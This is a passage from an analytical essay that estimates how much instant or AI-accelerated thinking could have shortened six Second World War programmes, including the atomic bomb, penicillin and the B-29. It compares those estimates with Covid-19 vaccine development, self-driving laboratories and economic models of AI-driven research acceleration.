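| Plutonium in quantity | 28 | 10–13 | 0–1.75 | 5–10 | 0–2 | 0–1 |
| Implosion bomb, to the Trinity test | 31 | 13–16 | 0–1 | 12–16 | 0–0.5 | 0–1 |
| Penicillin in bulk | 34 | 16–19 | 1–3 | 5–13 | 1–2 | 4–11 |
| Proximity fuze, first shipment | 27 | 9–12 | 2–6 | 4–7 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| B-29, 150 ready bombers | 50 | 20–26 | 4–8 | 7–13 | 4–8 | 2–8 |

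The three atomic totals are counted from President Roosevelt's approval on 28 December 1942. The others are counted from the Oxford team's arrival in Peoria, the Navy's request for a fuze and the Air Corps's request for a bomber. The penalty is the total minus the Liberty ship's 15 to 18 months, except for the B-29, where it is the total minus 24 to 30 months. The delays in each row don't add up to the penalty, because some overlapped and the low estimates leave some months unexplained.

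Two rows differ from the earlier tables. The physical column for uranium now includes the 8 to 13 months that Oak Ridge spent making unfamiliar equipment and collecting the product. The implosion row now starts in December 1942 instead of August 1944, to make its total comparable with the others. Nearly all of implosion's penalty was the wait for Hanford's plutonium, so the two plutonium rows largely cover the same months.

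### How much instant thinking could have saved

The next table sets thinking time to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. The last column also removes all rework, as if perfect analysis had caught every fault before anyone built anything.

| Programme | Months saved | Share of total time | Share of penalty | Share of total time with no rework either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 0–3 | 0–10% | 0–23% | 3–16% |
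| Plutonium | 0–1.75 | 0–6% | 0–18% | 0–13% |
| Implosion bomb | 0–1 | 0–3% | 0–8% | 0–3% |
| Penicillin | 1–3 | 3–9% | 5–19% | 6–15% |
| Proximity fuze | 2–6 | 7–22% | 17–67% | 7–26% |
| B-29 | 4–8 | 8–16% | 15–40% | 16–32% |

Instant thinking would have saved at most 10 per cent of the total time in four of the six programmes. The possible saving was largest for the fuze, where instant thinking would have cut 27 months only to between 21 and 25. By Amdahl's law, that is a speed-up of at most 1.3.

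The figures in the last column are too high, because some of the rework came from bad workmanship and inexperienced operators. The uranium figure is capped at five months, and the implosion figure at one, because other parts of those programmes would not have been ready sooner.

The share of the penalty is larger because the same saving is divided by a smaller number:

share of penalty = share of total × (total time / penalty).

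The middle estimates for the B-29 are a saving of six months, a total of 50 and a penalty of 23, so the saving is 12 per cent of the total and 26 per cent of the penalty. Shares of the penalty also have wider ranges, because the low end divides the smallest saving by the longest penalty and the high end divides the largest saving by the shortest penalty. For the fuze, the saving is six months of a nine-month penalty, or 67 per cent. If a familiar fuze had taken only nine months, the penalty would have been 18 months and the saving 33 per cent of it, but the saving's share of the total would not have changed.

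This arithmetic assumes that faster thinking would save no time on a proven product. If instant thinking had saved six months on the B-29 and three on a proven bomber, the gap between them would have shrunk by only three months, or 13 per cent of the penalty. This is about the same as the 12 per cent saved on the total.

### What finished last

Thinking delayed the fuze and the B-29 most. Both were machines whose engineers could get most of the materials they needed, so the finishing date depended on making the design work. Uranium, plutonium and penicillin were substances that had to be accumulated, and plants could not make them quickly even after engineers understood the process.

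The pattern rests on fewer independent cases than the table lists, because the three atomic programmes shared a start date, a commander and many of their scientists. Spending on the bomb still fits the pattern, since most of the money went on plant that had to be built before it could make anything. By Wellerstein's figures, about 73 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on building plant and 27 per cent on running it. At K-25 and Hanford, construction accounted for almost 90 per cent of spending.

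Money is a poor measure of thought, however. Ord calculates that all the scientific work on the bomb cost about 8 per cent of the total, but he points out that scientists were cheap to hire and very hard to find. He separates "insight", which is sudden progress by a few talented people, from "grind", which money and ordinary labour can buy. He thinks implosion would probably have been impossible in time without three experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. This is compatible with the estimate that faster thinking would have saved Los Alamos at most one month, because that estimate assumes the laboratory already had such people. Without them, it might have had no plutonium bomb at all.

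### Fast tests, slow tests and rework

Testing speed explains the differences less neatly. The fuze engineers had the fastest test rounds, at two days, and thinking made up the largest share of their delay. But the B-29 programme had the next largest thinking share, even though its first prototype flew only once every four or five days on average.

The fuze and B-29 programmes probably reached similar figures for different reasons. Fuze tests were short, so thinking took up a noticeable part of each one. The B-29's designers had few chances to test, so mistakes they could have caught on paper often survived until the factories had installed their tools, which is why the B-29 also had the most rework.

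Rework was greatest at Y-12 and on the B-29, where builders went ahead before the tests finished. The Navy also ordered the fuze early, but rework was small because Crosley could change its production line within a day or so. At Y-12, a faulty magnet coil had to be shipped back to its maker.

### Who paid for the risk

Late decisions delayed the atomic programmes by at most two months and the fuze by at most one, but they delayed penicillin by 4 to 11 months and the B-29 by 2 to 8. The best explanation is who carried the risk. The government paid for the atomic plants and the fuze, whereas the drug companies mostly had to put their own money into penicillin. The government paid for the B-29 too, but the bomber depended on an engine maker that had other products to deliver.

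*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid for much of the civilian war research, kept such delays short. It could review a proposal within a week, and contractors almost always started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before they signed a contract. It asked for research on a stated problem without dictating the method. For natural penicillin, officials had to persuade the companies with evidence from early trials, antitrust waivers and help getting equipment.

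Money and authority can shorten this kind of delay, but faster design would not have removed it. Even with a perfect plan for a deep tank, a drug company in 1942 would still have had to risk its own equipment.

### Spending money to avoid thinking

The uranium row shows little thinking delay partly because the government paid to try several methods at once. Gross and Sampat find that the research office usually backed rival methods when it was very unsure which would work. The office's malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Radar researchers worked more in sequence, improving one version after another, because the basic science was already well known and Britain had supplied the most important component.

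The economist Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, worked out what this approach costs. Suppose there are ten possible methods, each with a one in five chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

A team that tries all ten at once finishes in one period and pays for ten attempts. A team that tries them one at a time and stops at the first success takes about 4.5 periods on average and pays for about 4.5 attempts. Trying all ten at once therefore costs about 2.2 times as much but takes less than a quarter of the time.

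Speed costs more when planners want greater certainty of success. In Scherer's calculations, compressing 25 periods of trials into one multiplied the expected cost by about 4.3 for a 99 per cent chance of success, but only by about 1.4 for a 50 per cent chance. He concludes that trying several methods at once is most worthwhile when success would bring large, lasting benefits, which is roughly how the atomic planners saw a bomb.

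Two of Scherer's assumptions fit Oak Ridge badly. He assumes that a second success is worthless, but the three rival enrichment plants ended up feeding one another, so all of them contributed to the first bomb. He also starts by assuming that the methods do not affect one another. Scherer notes that a team running every method at once cannot use what it learns from the first attempt to improve the second. S-50 benefited from that kind of learning, because it copied a plant the Navy had already designed.

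Gross and Sampat repeat the claim that the search for synthetic penicillin slowed investment in fermentation plants, and they treat this as a possible drawback of pursuing rival methods side by side.

How much delay the spending avoided is unknown, but it could matter a lot. If the committee in 1942 had insisted on finding the best enrichment method before building anything, and this had taken six months, the uranium programme would have lasted 37 months, with 6 to 9 of them spent on thinking. Faster thinking could then have saved at most 16 to 24 per cent of the programme's time, instead of 0 to 10 per cent. It is therefore worth more to a government that can't afford to build three plants at once.

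### The cost of haste

Economists have tried to measure how much more a project costs when it finishes sooner. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) collected data on this trade-off for 29 product innovations and studied what determined its shape. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* examined 20 projects that set up factories abroad with American technology. Speeding up a project raised its costs, and raised them proportionally more when nobody had sold the technology before and when the project was large. The atomic plants and the B-29 had both features.

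Other evidence suggests that finishing faster can save money. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (*Time compression (dis)economies*, 2018) studied 459 oil and gas projects between 1997 and 2010. They estimated that finishing a month sooner would have cut the average project's cost by $6.3 million, and that only 12 per cent faced a real cost of going faster. Wood (*Time Is Money*, 2013) reports that earlier studies of American defence programmes link long schedules with high costs, and that programmes with long schedules tend to slip further.

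These findings can be reconciled. Most oil and gas companies build kinds of plant they already understand, and when a project is slow they have to keep paying for staff and equipment. On a novel project, the builders may also have to tear out what they built too soon. Wood's evidence doesn't show that hurrying a programme would have made it cheaper, since a programme in technical trouble will usually be both late and expensive.

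The main drawback of haste in the wartime programmes was rework. According to Gosling's history for the Department of Energy, the Manhattan Project's planners settled their plant designs knowing that later findings would force changes. Some of the work classified as rework in the table was therefore thinking that they had chosen to postpone.

Money could not speed up every kind of learning. Srikanth, Anand and Stan found that British fertility clinics that gained experience faster had lower success rates, and that the effect was stronger in clinics that mainly treated complex cases (*The origins of time compression diseconomies*, 2021). A clinic is very different from a bomber factory, but the workers in Wichita and the operators at Y-12 also needed practice, and a better design would have removed only part of that need.

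### Overlapping delays

Because tasks overlapped, thinking and construction could both hold up a programme in the same month. That month could be saved only by removing both delays, so any rule for dividing it between them is arbitrary.

Setting only the thinking time to zero partly avoids this problem, but the answer still depends on what else is held fixed. At Los Alamos, instant thinking would have saved little time without more plutonium. Extra plutonium alone would also have saved little time, because the design was not ready much before the test. Both changes together would have saved more than the sum of their separate effects.

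The ceiling therefore assumes that faster thinking would have left the rest of the programme unchanged. A planner who knew that design would be quick might have ordered the factories earlier, and the savings could then have been larger. This would affect the fuze and B-29 estimates most, because manufacturers in both programmes were waiting for parts of the design to be finalised.

Programmes also adjust their pace to the slowest task. Ord notes that the United States completed its uranium and plutonium bombs within days of each other, despite using entirely different methods, and he credits strict timetabling and a willingness to spend money. According to Atomic Archive's *Manhattan Project Chronology*, Vannevar Bush told the Army's chief of staff on 7 August 1944 that a uranium bomb would almost certainly be ready by 1 August 1945 and that small implosion bombs might be ready by the middle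 of that year. Both forecasts were very close. When a task is done to such a timetable, the records can show it taking longer than it needed to.

### Where the clock starts

A different starting date would change the atomic figures considerably. Roosevelt approved production of the bomb on 19 January 1942, more than eleven months before he approved the detailed plans. According to the Department of Energy history, no single decision created the project, and the essential pieces were already in place that January.

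Counted from January 1942, the uranium programme took about 42 months instead of 31. Much of the added time went on research and choosing between methods. If half of that added time was thinking that held up the plants, the high estimate of thinking delay would rise from 3 months to about 8.5, or 20 per cent of the total, which is double the earlier ceiling. However, Fermi's team also spent part of 1942 collecting graphite and uranium and building the first reactor.

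Counting from an even earlier date would include thinking done without wartime pressure. Fleming had discovered penicillin 13 years before the Oxford team reached Peoria, and Wright had been running the B-29's engine since 1937. James Conant, a leader of the research office, argued that people should do basic research before a crisis, and that in a crisis they had to make good use of what they already knew. The estimates therefore cover only the thinking that remained once a programme had begun.

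### Programmes that failed

All six programmes succeeded, which probably makes thinking look less important than it was, because a programme stopped by a missing idea would not appear in a table of successes. Bush also favoured projects that could help win the war, so those that needed years of research tended not to start. Gross and Sampat report that he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets partly because it was more likely to be ready in time.

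Ord compares the atomic programmes of five major powers, several of which lost years to mistakes in reasoning or measurement. A reactor needs a material such as graphite to slow its neutrons. German scientists measured graphite's quality wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce. They also arranged most of their experimental reactors in layers, and did not try a more efficient lattice of separate uranium lumps until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Soviet scientists assumed an even mixture of uranium and graphite, which led them to think a reactor would need enriched uranium. Once spies told them in 1943 that other countries were using natural uranium, they found the lattice almost immediately.

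The American programme also needed help. For two years it did not consider a bomb that used fast neutrons, until British scientists explained why slow ones would not work.

Wellerstein disagrees about what mattered most in Germany. He argues that the Germans were not very far behind in their scientific understanding, and that never coming close to an industrial programme hurt them much more than any error in theory. Both accounts could be true, because a government is unlikely to pay for huge plants while its own scientists doubt the method will work. But even after correcting the mistake about graphite, Germany would still have had to build the plants, with little time to do it.

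A sample that included failures would therefore show more cases in which thinking decided the result. However, the ceiling measures savings for programmes that had already found a workable method, and those savings would not necessarily be larger.

### Hindsight

Insights look easier afterwards than they were. The idea that a uranium atom could split seems simple now, but Ord writes that physicists and chemists missed it for four years while splitting uranium in their own laboratories. An idea can also follow quickly once the right fact is available. Ord writes that only two people had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the six years before the discovery of fission. After the news became public in January 1939, three people or teams independently worked out that fission might cause one, all within about a week.

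This supports classifying a delay by what had to arrive before the next step. The physicists who saw the possibility in 1939 had a new fact that those of 1936 lacked, and were not necessarily better thinkers. Similarly, faster thinking would have helped the fuel engineers at Hanford or the penicillin researchers at Peoria only if they already had the observations their ideas depended on.

Earlier knowledge could also have done harm. Ord suggests that if the Los Alamos scientists had foreseen that reactor-made plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb, they might have abandoned plutonium altogether, because implosion looked so difficult. By the time they found out, Hanford was nearly ready to start and they had little choice but to make implosion work. So instant thinking might not have saved even the month that the table allows.

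The evidence may exaggerate the part that thinking played. Gross and Sampat advise reading histories of wartime research cautiously, because participants wrote many of them and some had policies to promote. Many details in the case histories come from participants' interviews and memoirs. Grills left an account of his evening's insight at Hanford, but the people who then checked thousands of cans for leaks left much less of a record, so the time their work took is harder to estimate.

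## How much AI-directed design could shorten a new programme

Even instant thinking would have saved the six wartime programmes at most 22 per cent of their time if each had still run the same tests. People who expect much larger savings from AI usually think a good enough designer would need fewer tests.

### Can thinking replace tests?

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that better thinking can reduce the time spent on experiments. The page is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They accept that fast thinkers still have to wait for results. In their example, a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 1.2 hours, making the whole trip only 2.5 times as fast.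 But they think research is more flexible than shopping, because a researcher who thinks harder can often avoid a test or find a quicker one.

They list six ways to do this. The wartime programmes contain cases for and against each of them.

| Way to need fewer or faster tests | Where it worked or could have worked | Where it would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in existing observations | The wobble in the B-29's engine, which followed from its geometry | The strength with which xenon absorbs neutrons, which nobody had measured |
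| Find a faster test that is just as reliable | Running one engine cylinder on a stand instead of flying a bomber | Reduction gears that failed only in long climbs |
| Run many quick, rough tests side by side | Screening 1,000 moulds at once | Improving one mould over ten generations |
| Combine several tests and untangle the results | Varying several ingredients of the penicillin broth together | The second B-29 prototype, which crashed and ended its own tests |
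| Build equipment that tests faster | Crosley's production line, which allowed a two-day round for the fuze | Punched-card machines, which took about half a year to reach Los Alamos |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | The spare fuel channels at Hanford | The implosion bomb, because there was too little plutonium to try several designs |

Hanford's spare channels are the best evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because DuPont added them without xenon in mind. But not every design has room for such a margin. The B-29's engineers could not simply add a much bigger engine, because the extra weight would have reduced the plane's range.

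Existing observations can replace a test only when someone also has a theory that connects them to the answer. The laws of motion made that connection for the wobble in the B-29's engine. No theory made it for how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons, and physicists still measure such figures. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein, whose theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it on new data during the 1919 eclipse. That case is more like the wobble than the xenon, because astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit.

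Their other main example is the Human Genome Project, which finished its fifteen-year plan two years early, a saving of 13 per cent. They stress that researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, with better methods and equipment. So the researchers did remove the bottleneck, but it took them about eleven years.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reaches a less hopeful answer with an economic model. Benjamin Jones treats research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. A number called θ measures how badly a slow task holds back the others. At θ = −1, progress follows the same kind of average as in Amdahl's law, and the slow tasks dominate. Suppose that machines account for a share *s* of research spending and become infinitely productive. At θ = −1, progress per dollar then rises by a factor of

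1 / (1 − *s*)².

If *s* is one third, the factor is 2.25. Amdahl's law accounts for a factor of 1.5, and another factor of 1.5 comes from researchers moving the money they no longer need for machines to the remaining tasks. The machines include microscopes and buildings, which AI does not improve. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, the factor falls to 1.44.

Progress speeds up much more in the model if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. An AI with unlimited intelligence would make progress at most four times as fast if it handled a quarter of those tasks, and up to 225 times as fast if it handled nine tenths. For progress to be ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half. The range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them.

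Jones chose θ = −1 partly because an earlier study he co-wrote found a median close to that value across hundreds of fields. That study compared teams made up of different people, not teams using different machines. Jones also argues that although his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, economists do not understand the economy vastly better as a result.

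For the fuze, Amdahl's law gave a speed-up of at most 1.3. If thinking had also taken 22 per cent of the spending, Jones's formula would give 1.6, because the money saved on design would pay for faster work elsewhere. Section T already had nearly all the money it could use, so it would have seen little of the gain beyond 1.3. A peacetime project with a fixed budget would benefit more from such savings.

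Nathan DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from a more generous premise in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). He supposes that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all the scientific work a computer can do, and asks what would then hold science back. He names four things: choosing which questions to pursue, getting access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and having an institution that can take responsibility for a decision.

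He agrees with the objection that capable AI would make choosing and checking take less effort too, but only up to the point where a task needs something that reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made. In his hypothetical example, AI systems search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. They propose 10,000 compositions and simulate them to pick 40, but the laboratory can make only six and has instrument time for only two.

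Simulation can save a lot of laboratory time in such a search, but DeBardeleben notes that its predictions depend on real-world data. Los Alamos had the same problem in 1945, when its calculations led to a working design but underestimated the Trinity explosion by a factor of five.

Where the test is a calculation, AI already works very quickly. DeBardeleben describes a public table of record-size networks in graph theory with 126 entries. In 2026, up to 7 October, contributors replaced records 192 times in 80 of its entries, although he cautions that this does not prove AI was the cause. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had written after receiving about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of its chatbot's computing. People now have to check the proofs, and some that no computer has verified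 may contain errors.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the need for data may slow AI down, and DeBardeleben admits that reasoning can rule out many experiments. The wartime record supports a position between theirs. Better thinking could have saved every programme some rounds of testing, and perhaps half of them where the physics was well understood. The atomic programmes would still have needed a few essential measurements, though better thinking could have led people to make one of them, on xenon, months earlier.

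### An estimate from biomedical research

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, by Konstantin Hebenstreit and colleagues in Vienna, gives separate estimates of how much AI could speed up thinking and physical work. The team searched for speed-ups published in the five years to March 2025 and found 20 figures in 16 publications. Most were either low (below 3 times) or high (above 10 times for physical tasks and above 50 times for cognitive ones). They took the low group as what AI of that time could achieve across a whole project, about 2 times for both kinds of work. From the high group they chose 25 times for physical tasks and 100 times for cognitive tasks as what future AI might achieve.

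They applied these figures to a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months depend on living things and cannot be shortened.

| | Thinking | Laboratory work | Fixed biological time | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 months | 1 |
| Both twice as fast | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 months | 1.8 |
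| Thinking 100 times as fast | 0.24 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 months | 3 |
| Thinking 100 times, laboratory 25 times as fast | 0.24 | 0.36 | 3 | 3.6 months | 10 |

In the last row, the fixed three months grow from 8 per cent of the project to 83 per cent.

This tenfold speed-up is far above anything in the wartime estimates, mainly because thinking takes up two thirds of the hypothetical project. The eight researchers consulted gave a similar share, 73 per cent, for projects they had led. But their figure includes writing and publishing papers, which they ranked among the slowest tasks and which a secret weapons programme does not need. The calculation also assumes that tasks run one after another. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is roughly offset by the idle periods they also left out.

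On the wartime figures, doubling the speed of thinking would have saved one to three of the fuze's 27 months and two to four of the B-29's 50, which is between about 4 and 11 per cent in both cases.

The eight researchers, all of whom had led or coordinated studies in leading journals, doubted the high figures. All seven who answered the question on designing experiments thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same for forming hypotheses. Seven of the eight also thought 25-fold was too high for carrying out experiments. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people can only be done so fast. The researchers found large speed-ups in paperwork, such as ethics approvals, more believable. Eight people are a small sample, and scientists may underrate tools that could replace part of their own work.

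The study also leaves out the question that divides Yudkowsky and Soares from Jones. It covers only faster versions of the experiments biologists run now, not simulations that would replace experiments or better choices that would reduce their number. According to the study, these could shorten even the fixed part. The tenfold figure is therefore not an upper limit, although it already assumes AI and robots far better than those of 2025.

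### What automated laboratories have achieved

A self-driving laboratory combines robots that run experiments with software that picks the next experiment from the results so far. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe one, a robot chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days. A person who needed half a day for each would have taken 344 days, about 43 times as long.

Most of that gain came from running many samples at once and working day and night. The system ran 43 batches of 16 samples, one batch every four and a half hours. With enough equipment and colleagues, a chemist who needs half a day for one experiment could complete a batch nearly as often. The robot's advantage is therefore much smaller than 43-fold when each result is needed to plan the next experiment.

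Fewer experiments would help more. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how much these laboratories reduce the number of experiments needed to reach a given goal, and how much better their results are than those of a reference strategy. Published figures for the improvement in results differ by a factor of more than 100, but the improvement consistently peaks at 10 to 20 experiments for each variable the software adjusts.

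AI-directed design suits some of the wartime programmes much better than others. With five variables, the software would work best after 50 to 100 experiments. The fuze engineers could fire that many shells in a morning. At its early rate, the first B-29 prototype would have needed 7 to 15 months to make that many flights. A single-cylinder test stand might have been quicker, if it had reproduced the fault.

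Speeding up one step can also shorten the whole job by much less. Hebenstreit and colleagues report one company's claim that its remote-controlled laboratory produces data 90 times faster, in a day instead of three months, but that its customers' time to publication falls from about two years to one. In a protein-engineering project, automated design and testing took six months, including time spent on shipping, compared with 6 to 12 months by ordinary methods. The project's scientists thought that better planning could have cut the time to two months, and that a laboratory running without interruption might have needed only a week or two.

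Drug discovery shows the difference between a design and a product. One company used AI to find a drug candidate for a lung disease in 18 months, where the usual time is at least five to six years. The candidate was then ready for the studies that come before human trials. If those studies, the trials and approval took another seven years, the total would fall from 150 months to 102:

(66 + 84) / (18 + 84) ≈ 1.5.

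A design stage more than three times as fast would make the whole programme about 1.5 times as fast, even if every trial succeeded. The seven-year figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a new medicine.

Automated discoveries also need checking. The A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory, became well known in 2023 for making new compounds. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that, after a correction in *Nature*, the laboratory's results no longer count as a settled discovery of 43 new materials. The laboratory did make target compounds, judged by revised criteria for identifying their structures. Its robots could run day and night, but it took about three years to settle what they had made.

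Mistakes matter more when AI controls equipment than when it only writes text. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command in a laboratory can break an instrument, waste scarce material or hurt someone. At Los Alamos in 1945, one such command could have used up a large part of the world's plutonium.

There is much less evidence about AI-designed engines, aircraft or industrial plants. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) argue that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to build. They could name only one public analysis that starts from explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could double in weeks.

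### The Covid-19 vaccines as a check

The Covid-19 vaccines are a useful modern comparison because their designers finished almost at once. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in the second week of January 2020. By 13 January the drug company Moderna and the American National Institutes of Health had settled their vaccine's sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later.

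| Period in 2020 | Days | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Making and checking the first batch, up to the first volunteer's injection |
| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Small trials of safety and dose |
| 27 July to 18 December | 144 | A trial with about 30,000 people, then review |

Two days of design are about 0.6 per cent of the whole. Reducing them to nothing would have made no practical difference.

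The last period could not have shrunk much by thought alone. Volunteers had two injections four weeks apart, and the trial counted infections from two weeks after the second, so no volunteer could contribute a result in less than six weeks. The researchers then had to wait for people to catch the disease. At the first analysis 95 had fallen ill, 90 of them in the group that received a dummy injection and five in the vaccinated group. Since the groups were the same size, the vaccine had prevented about

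1 − 5/90 ≈ 94 per cent

of cases. More volunteers would have produced 95 cases sooner, but each would still have needed the six weeks.

Eleven months was much faster than the previous record for a vaccine, which was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Much of the improvement came from methods the wartime planners had also used. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages they would normally have run in sequence.

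The two-day design also depended on years of earlier research, including a great many experiments. Scientists had learned from related coronaviruses how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape, and others had spent decades working out how to deliver genetic instructions into cells. Counting from January 2020 leaves out this work, just as counting penicillin's development from 1941 leaves out Fleming and the Oxford team. The case therefore supports the view that design can become very quick once the experiments are done, but it offers little evidence on whether better thinkers could have done without those experiments.

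### Three scenarios

The wartime programmes allow a version of the analysis that Denain and Ho want, using technologies whose difficulty is known. Each scenario below includes the changes from the one before it.

1. **Faster thinking.** AI does the thinking ten times as fast, which removes 90 per cent of the thinking delay.
2. **Fewer test rounds.** Better analysis also removes half of the test rounds and half of the rework, because a designer who can predict a test result can also catch some faults before construction.
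3. **Directed crews.** AI also plans and supervises the people who build the plant and run the tests.

The third scenario needs a figure for how much faster AI-directed crews would work. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that AI direction of human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would wear cameras and microphones and receive advice as they worked, and AI would reorganise whole factories. The group multiplies three rough gains: a doubling from higher output per worker, a tripling from better-run organisations, and a doubling from office workers moving to manual jobs. It rounds the product, 12, to 10. It calls the paper a rough research note and says it is uncertain about the size of each gain.

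Ten times the output doesn't mean finishing in a tenth of the time. A contractor with ten times the capacity can put up ten buildings at once, but still has to build each one's walls before its roof. Forethought itself says that building a factory in weeks instead of one or two years would add very large costs and probably require new technology.

The Liberty yards suggest a more modest figure. Among the yards that started at nearly the same time, the faster group had done about 1.5 times as much work as the slower one (95 per cent against 62.5, taking the middle of each range). This serves as the low estimate for directed crews. The high estimate is 3, the gain that Forethought expects from better-run organisations. For work in which crews set the pace, the saving is

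months of work × (1 − 1/speed-up),

which is one third of the time at the low estimate and two thirds at the high one.

The next table gives the two inputs that the earlier comparison did not list separately. The months of crew-paced work are rough estimates based on the dates in each case history.

| Programme | Test rounds (months) | Crew-paced work (months) | Basis for the crew-paced figure |
|---|---|---|---|
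| Uranium | 1–2 | 10 | Y-12, from breaking ground to four working tracks, less four months of faults |
| Plutonium | 0–1 | 12 | B Reactor, from starting its water plant to completion |
| Penicillin | 4–8 | 4 | Pfizer's conversion of the ice factory |
| Proximity fuze | 3–5 | 6 | Pilot order to first shipment, less about four months for trials and the safety clock |
| B-29 | 6–10 | 9 | First production bomber to 150 ready bombers |

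Thinking delayed the B-29, for example, by 4 to 8 months, and removing 90 per cent of that delay would save 3.6 to 7.2 months. Halving the test rounds would save another 3 to 5 months, and halving the 4 to 8 months of rework would save 2 to 4, for a subtotal of 8.6 to 16.2 months. Directed crews would save 3 to 6 of the nine months of production, bringing the total to 11.6 to 22.2 months.

| Programme | Total time (months) | Faster thinking | Also fewer test rounds | Also directed crews |
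|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 31 | 0–2.7 (0–9%) | 1–5 (3–16%) | 4.3–11.7 (14–38%) |
| Plutonium | 28 | 0–1.6 (0–6%) | 0–3.1 (0–11%) | 4–11.1 (14–40%) |
| Implosion bomb | 31 | 0–2.5 (0–8%) | 0–4.1 (0–13%) | 4–7 (13–23%) |
| Penicillin | 34 | 0.9–2.7 (3–8%) | 3.4–7.7 (10–23%) | 4.7–10.4 (14–31%) |
| Proximity fuze | 27 | 1.8–5.4 (7–20%) | 3.3–8.4 (12–31%) | 5.3–12.4 (20–46%) |
| B-29 | 50 | 3.6–7.2 (7–14%) | 8.6–16.2 (17–32%) | 11.6–22.2 (23–44%) |

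The earlier comparison kept Hanford's delivery dates fixed, so it allowed a saving of only a month on the implosion bomb. In the implosion row here, AI speeds up Hanford too, and the bomb's saving is Hanford's plus up to a month. In the third scenario, the laboratory's work limits the saving. The laboratory spent eleven months on the bomb after its reorganisation in August 1944, and the estimate assumes that it would still have needed at least four months.

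The high figures for uranium include a similar assumption. In the second scenario, the saving is at most five months, because the rest of the bomb would not have been ready any sooner. The third scenario assumes that directed crews would also have finished the other parts earlier.

As in the earlier tables, the high figures include some overlapping delays more than once, so the true saving is more likely to be in the lower or middle part of each range.

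In the second scenario, the middle estimates of time saved are about 55 per cent of the novelty penalty for both the fuze (5.9 of 10.5 months) and the B-29 (12.4 of 23 months). The third scenario has no comparable figure, because directed crews would also have built Liberty ships, a proven technology, faster. They could finish a new technology many months earlier and barely narrow the gap between it and a proven one.

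### How sensitive the results are

As in the invented example, further speedups save little extra time. If thinking took no time, the B-29 programme would save at most another 0.8 months over the first scenario. If crews worked ten times as fast instead of three times, the saving on its nine months of production would rise from six months to 8.1.

Removing more test rounds would make a bigger difference. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a projection that software which chooses its own experiments could make materials research 5 to 20 times as fast. A fivefold cut in successive test rounds would remove 80 per cent of them instead of half, saving the B-29 another 1.8 to 3 months and penicillin another 1.2 to 2.4. However, the projection came from materials research, where samples are small and cheap, and B-29 engineers could not have had a new bomber for each test.

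The first scenario may be too generous for genuinely new problems, where *The Novelty Bottleneck* expects human effort to keep growing in proportion to the size of the task. The paper also gives a simple example of how errors build up. If each of 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

A programme that relies on AI for long chains of design work would need people or reliable automatic tests to check the work along the way. The paper treats time spent on physical work as a delay on top of the time this checking takes.

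Directing crews may be harder than Forethought expects. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research, including scientists who make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion. The interviewees gave three reasons for not using AI in this work: a mistake could ruin months of effort, computers were hard to use in places such as clean rooms, and AI lacked the feel for materials that people acquire by handling them. Most preferred to do the work themselves, with a system that kept records and warned them of lapses.

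Their objections would have applied to much of the wartime work. Kistiakowsky repaired flawed explosive castings by hand, and workers at Hanford learned to seal fuel by making thousands of cans. But the 12 were describing the AI they knew, mostly chatbots. A system that monitored every can and leak might have spotted a pattern sooner than any foreman. Wartime managers could also order people to follow instructions, which a university laboratory cannot do.

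None of the scenarios shortens decision delay, which was longest for penicillin and the B-29. AI might have helped in a case like S-50, where the project needed someone who had read both the Army's and the Navy's reports. But secrecy rules kept those reports apart, and would have kept them from an AI system too. DeBardeleben's point about responsibility also applies, because an AI adviser could not have taken the drug companies' risk for them.

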